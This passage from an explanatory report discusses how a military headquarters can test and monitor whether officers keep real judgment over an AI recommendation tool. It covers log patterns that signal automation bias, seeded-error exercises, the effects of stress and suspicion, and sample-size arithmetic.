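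Logs can give an earlier warning if they record the full list on the screen, the software version, the officer's first judgment, the sources she opened and the time of each step. Several patterns should prompt a closer look:

- Officers spend less time per case or open a second source less often, although the cases are no easier.
- Their written reasons repeat the same phrases.
- Weeks go by without anyone proposing an option that was not on the list.
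- Officers' first judgments start to differ from the tool's much more often, or almost never differ, which may mean that they look at its answer first.
- One shift makes nearly all the overrides.

The exercise provides a baseline. If officers opened a second source in 80% of exercise cases but in only 60 of the last 100 live ones, the drop is far too large to be chance, though the live cases may have been simpler. Boardman and McNeish also want people to have a way to report that they have lost control. A headquarters that receives no such reports may be working well, or its officers may be afraid to send them.

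None of these figures should become a personal target. An officer who knows that her superiors expect a 20% override rate can meet it by rejecting every fifth recommendation. The commander should also decide in advance how to respond to a bad result, such as by reducing the number of recommendations per shift or suspending the tool, because that decision is harder to make in the middle of a campaign.

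### Fear, fatigue and suspicion

Testers can imitate some of the pressures of real operations by running the cases at the end of a night shift, keeping the queue full and having a superior telephone to ask what is taking so long, but they cannot reproduce the fear of dying or of killing a family. According to research that Stadelmann and colleagues review, heavy workload and time pressure weaken people's attention and make them more likely to defer to a machine. Officers therefore probably catch more errors in exercises than they would in real operations, although stress can also make people reject good advice, as on the *Vincennes*. If officers miss many errors in an exercise, the force has good reason to change the tool or the way they work with it, but it learns less if they catch nearly all of them.

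Officers who expect seeded errors will also be more suspicious than usual, so they may accept fewer errors and reject more good advice than they would in operations. This would affect both groups in the exercise, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than either group's own rates. But the comparison could still understate the benefit of a prompt, because officers who are already checking everything have less to gain from one.

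Making the seeded errors rarer and spreading them over months of routine training would reduce suspicion but require more recommendations. If only 5% of recommendations are seeded errors, each group needs 1,800 recommendations to include 90 errors. The force can tell officers that training sometimes includes errors without saying when, then compare their behaviour in training with the live logs. If they spend 90 seconds on a case in training and 30 in operations, the error rate from training does not describe their real work.
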